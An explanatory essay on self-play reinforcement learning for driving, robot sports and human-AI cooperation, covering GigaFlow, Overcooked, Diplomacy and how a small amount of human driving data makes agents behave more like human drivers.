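A self-driving car has to share the road with people who took no part in its training, but in self-play it meets only copies of itself. If the copies are good enough substitutes for people, developers don't have to record thousands of hours of human driving. Self-play would save even more work if a simple reward were enough, because the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues reviewed had taken much trial and error to design and were still flawed.

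### 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated traffic

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a driving policy without any recordings of human drivers (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). Their simulator, GigaFlow, puts up to 150 road users on a map and gives each one random destinations. A single neural network controls all of them, including trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometers, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The researchers put the cost at under $5 per million kilometers, which comes to less than $8,000 for the whole run.

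They then tested the policy on three public benchmarks without further training.

| Benchmark | Other traffic | Best earlier score | GigaFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Programmed cars, plus staged hazards such as a pedestrian who darts into the road | 88.3 | 94.7 |
| nuPlan | Cars that start from real traffic positions and follow simple rules | 92.2 | 93.8 |
| Waymax | Cars that follow the paths of recorded drivers but adjust their speed by rule | 94.3 | 99.2 |

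Waymax has no overall score, so the researchers made one from progress, collisions and driving off the road. No live person took part in any of the tests.

The policy had 187 collisions in Waymax's 44,097 scenarios, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. Each scenario lasts 8 seconds, so the policy had one avoidable collision in about 20 hours of driving. In another test, where every car was a copy of the policy set to drive cautiously, the cars averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. The two tests differed in other ways, including faulty sensor data in Waymax, but the gap suggests that the 17.5-year figure is a poor measure of how safely the policy drives among drivers that aren't copies of it.

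### What the reward contains

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward function minimalistic. It has nine terms, one of which has two parts. Most of the weights vary randomly between agents, within ranges the researchers chose.

| Term | Reward or penalty |
|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for coming within 2 to 12 meters of a point on the route, and for slowing down at the final one |
| Collision | −(0 to 3), minus 0.1 for each meter per second of speed |
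| Leaving the road | −(0 to 3) |
| Comfort | −(0 to 0.1) for each limit on acceleration or jerk that the car exceeds |
| Lane: direction | A penalty for facing against the lane's direction, larger at speed, and a tiny reward for staying parallel to it |
| Lane: position | A small penalty for straying from a preferred position in the lane |
| Speed | +0.0025 per second for moving along the lane at more than 2.5 meters per second |
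| Reversing | −(0.00025 to 0.0075) per second |
| Stop line | −(0 to 1) for crossing at a red light |
| Time | −0.000025 per second, except when standing still |

At the highest collision weight, the penalty for a crash at 10 meters per second is 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4, which equals the reward for reaching the destination and three points along the way. Leaving aside the smaller terms and the discount factor, a car that crashed once on every such trip would score about the same as a parked one, so this reward function would do badly on the test that Knox and colleagues applied. The trained policy crashes much less than once per trip because, with enough practice in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, it can collect the rewards and avoid crashes as well.

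The random weights also make the traffic more varied. Some agents run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. An agent knows its own weights but not anyone else's, so it has to learn to drive among all of them. The researchers also made up to 5% of agents occasionally blind to other vehicles and had up to 10% brake at random moments. They kept red lights to ten seconds or less during training, because an agent that discounts future rewards might otherwise gain by driving through. To find rare bugs in the simulator, they trained many policies and watched videos of the crashes.

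Self-play therefore removed the need for demonstrations, but people still had to design the reward. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the result with open-source software, with the eventual aim of driving in Tartu, Estonia. The attempt did not reach GigaFlow's performance. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues worked entirely in simulation and gave the policy the positions of nearby vehicles instead of camera images. The truck software company PlusAI (2026) says it uses self-play for a commercial system, but a separate safety layer checks each planned path for collisions before the truck follows it.

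### Robots that play sports

Sports seem well suited to self-play on physical robots, since players give each other practice. *X-Box* (2026), a paper on humanoid boxing, cites two studies of soccer. In 2024, Haarnoja and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to teach a two-legged robot soccer skills. Another team published a study of vision-guided humanoid players in 2026.

*Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares a robot air hockey agent trained only against a standard opponent with one that also used self-play. The agent without self-play beat the standard opponent by an average of 14.5 to 0.1, a wider margin than the self-play agent's. But it lost to the self-play agent by 14.3 to 0.7, because it had learned to beat one particular opponent. *A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (2024) describes an entry in which an agent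 trained against saved versions of three earlier agents, each with a different style of play that people had to choose.

Research on humanoid robots has made less use of self-play. *HITTER* (2025) reports that two table tennis robots with the same policy could keep up a game, but the robots had not trained together, and a person had to serve. In *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026), two copies of the policy played each other in simulation and managed up to 25 consecutive returns. This was only a test, and the paper leaves training by self-play to future work. One obstacle is that humanoids are fragile, and learning to compete involves many failed attempts. *RoboStriker* (2026) deals with this in boxing by having the agents choose from a learned set of movement codes, which a decoder turns into motion.

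### Two drivers on a narrow road

An opponent with strange habits usually makes air hockey easier, but a driver with strange habits can cause an accident. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road without markings. If both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, they pass safely and each gets a reward of 1. Otherwise they crash and each gets −1.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
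|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 | −1 |
| Keep right | −1 | 1 |

If the other driver keeps left with probability p, keeping left earns an average reward of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and keeping right earns 1 − 2p. Left is better whenever p is above one half. Two copies that start out keeping left 51% of the time will therefore move toward always keeping left, and two that start at 49% will end up keeping right. Either pair then earns the maximum reward of 1, so more training won't change which side it drives on.

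If a researcher trains many pairs of drivers separately, about half the pairs will settle on each side of the road, and drivers from different pairs will crash in about half of their meetings. A pair that learned to keep left will have a perfect record in self-play but will crash in a country where everyone keeps right.

A program that expects perfect play can score less than it should when a partner makes a mistake, but this doesn't happen with an opponent's mistakes in a two-player zero-sum game. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two small games in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the program picks a move that should score 3 against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it picks a move that should score 8 for both players, but its partner makes a mistake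 and they get 1, the worst result possible.

GigaFlow's cars keep to the correct side of the road because people marked the direction of each lane on the maps and wrote a penalty for driving against it. Other conventions, such as who goes first through a gap, are harder to write down, and some would never occur to a person. For example, Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable.

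### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive 20 points for each soup delivered. During training, they also received smaller rewards for intermediate steps, but these rewards gradually fell to zero.

Some agents trained by self-play or in a population of agents, and others trained with a model of a human player. To make this model, the researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens and applied behavior cloning to half of the recordings. They used the other half to make a second model, which served as the test partner.

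The agents trained only with other agents did very well with their usual partners and much worse with the human model. In one kitchen, the self-play agent had learned to use only one of two pots. When its partner filled the other, it stood waiting for soup from its own pot. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents moved as if everyone would walk in the same direction and kept bumping into partners who didn't.

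The researchers then had 60 people each play with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned the agents' habits after a few collisions and worked around them, which they can't do on a road.

### Varied partners instead of human data

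Training with a human model might help only because the model is less predictable than a copy of the agent. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but accepted that practice in a wide enough range of situations could make up most of the difference. Strouse, McKee and colleagues later found, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), that training with varied partners could work better than training with a human model.

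They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that the agents would settle on different conventions. They saved each one at the start of training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. This produced 96 partners with different habits and skill levels. A new agent then trained with all of them while they stayed fixed. On the narrow road, if half the partners keep left and half keep right, no fixed habit earns more than 0 on average. The agent has to watch which way the other driver is moving and do the same.

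In an online study, 114 people played 20 one-minute games each. Teams with the new agent delivered more soups than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a jointly trained population, or an agent trained with a human model. People also preferred the new agent to all three, although the preference over the agent trained with a human model was barely statistically significant.

The unskilled partners were especially important. With a simulated human partner, the new agent delivered 10.6 soups per game if it had trained with both unskilled and fully trained partners, but only 4.7 if it had trained with fully trained partners alone. Increasing the number of separately trained agents from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it to 128 raised them only to 10.8.

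This replaced a modest amount of human work with a great deal of computation. The human model learned from about 50 minutes of play, assuming the recordings ran at the same speed as the study. The 32 partners practiced for 32 billion steps, which would take about 200 years at that speed. The human model was also simple, so the study doesn't show that varied partners would beat a better model of people.

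Varied partners also have the same aim as the agent they are training. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. None of its practice partners had preferred tomatoes, because onion soup scored better. Later methods have tried to produce more varied conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports that, in a study with 25 people, participants scored higher in one kitchen with one such agent, CoMeDi, than with an expert human partner.

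### Staying close to human play

Some games have too many possible conventions for a population of agents to cover. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) give language as the clearest example, since agents that developed a language through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

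Diplomacy has seven players who compete for territory but need each other's help. In the version studied here, players can't talk, so they have to show their intentions through their moves. An earlier agent called DORA learned from scratch by self-play. It was better than any human at a two-player, zero-sum version, but it played poorly in the full game with six agents that imitated people.

Starting from human play helped DORA, but not enough. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) had already trained an agent to imitate more than 150,000 human games, then continued its training with self-play. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, self-play made that agent stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people, because it had moved away from the conventions it began with.

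The remedy is to charge the agent for moving away. Researchers first use behavior cloning to train a policy τ on human data and then keep it fixed. The agent's own policy π maximizes

average reward − λ × D(π‖τ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / τ(a))

The sum is over all actions a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the agent only pursues reward, and when λ is very high, it only imitates people.

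On the narrow road, suppose recordings show people keeping right 90% of the time. For an agent that always keeps right, D is log(1 / 0.9) ≈ 0.11. For one that always keeps left, it is log(1 / 0.1) ≈ 2.30. If λ is 0.1 and the agent always meets copies of itself, the totals are

always right: 1 − 0.1 × 0.11 ≈ 0.99

always left: 1 − 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.77

The reward alone didn't favor either side, so even a weak penalty can determine which one the agent chooses. Because the penalty is weak, the agent can also drop the 10% of cases in which people kept left, and so become better than the people it learned from. But a penalty this weak works only before the copies have settled on a side. If they all drive on the left, a car that switches alone will crash, which lowers its reward more than the penalty does.

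Bakhtin and colleagues combined the penalty with self-play and a search over possible moves. They tested the resulting agent, Diplodocus, in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six anonymous humans. The two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of all participants who played more than two games.

### Half an hour of driving

In *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied the same kind of penalty to driving. Their agents drove more like humans and coordinated better with recorded traffic. But their simulator was so slow that 140 million steps of practice took five days, which left little time to test how much human data the method needed. *SPACeR* (2025) instead kept its agents' behavior close to that of a large model of human driving trained on 500,000 recorded scenarios.

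Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) used a much faster simulator in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, which let them vary the amount of data. The reward was +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They reversed the order of the two policies in the penalty to D(τ‖π), which penalizes the agent most for ruling out something that people do. Each policy was trained for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, and training took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

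The table shows how often the policies failed in 9-second scenarios where all other road users followed recorded paths.

| Training | Human driving data | Collisions at fault | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, then practice in simulation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
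| Self-play with the penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of data cut collisions by two thirds, and 30 hours did not reduce them further. The agents also drove more considerately, keeping larger distances, giving way at intersections and taking 64 steps per trip instead of 38. With the penalty, 2% of the at-fault collisions happened at more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23% for self-play alone.

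However, the agents left the road more often, so the share of trips without any failure stayed at about 97%. A rate of 0.7% per 9-second scenario means roughly one at-fault collision every 21 minutes. Some of these collisions could hardly have been avoided, because a recorded car can't brake when someone is in its way, but the policy is far from ready for a real road. In the 200 most difficult scenarios, the at-fault collision rate was between 2.1% and 2.8%.

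The half hour also excludes the road layouts, starting positions and destinations used in self-play, which all came from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. This kind of data is much cheaper to collect than examples of good driving. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a way to adapt a policy to a new city through self-play on the city's maps, without any demonstrations from there.

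### When people still have to show how

Whether a task needs demonstrations depends on how many good solutions its reward allows and whether people will accept all of them. A contest such as air hockey doesn't need demonstrations to show which solutions people accept, although they can still help an agent discover difficult skills, as they did in StarCraft. In cooperative tasks, researchers can sometimes avoid demonstrations by writing the convention into the reward, as with GigaFlow's lanes, but this requires more reward design. Training with varied partners can also work, but it fails when people want something the reward doesn't measure.

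Otherwise someone has to supply examples of what people do. In driving, half an hour of recordings was enough because the agents had already learned to steer, brake and avoid obstacles through self-play. They only needed the recordings to learn which of many workable driving styles people use. Cornelisse and colleagues compare this with the imitation policy, which had to learn everything from recordings and used 52 days of them, about 2,500 times as much.

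The half-hour figure does not apply to every task. Overcooked took about 16 recorded games per kitchen, and a new kitchen needed new recordings. The Diplomacy agents used a large collection of human games, and Cornelisse and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had measured how few would be enough. They also can't yet predict how much data a new task will need, so a developer would have to collect some data, train the agent and test it with people.
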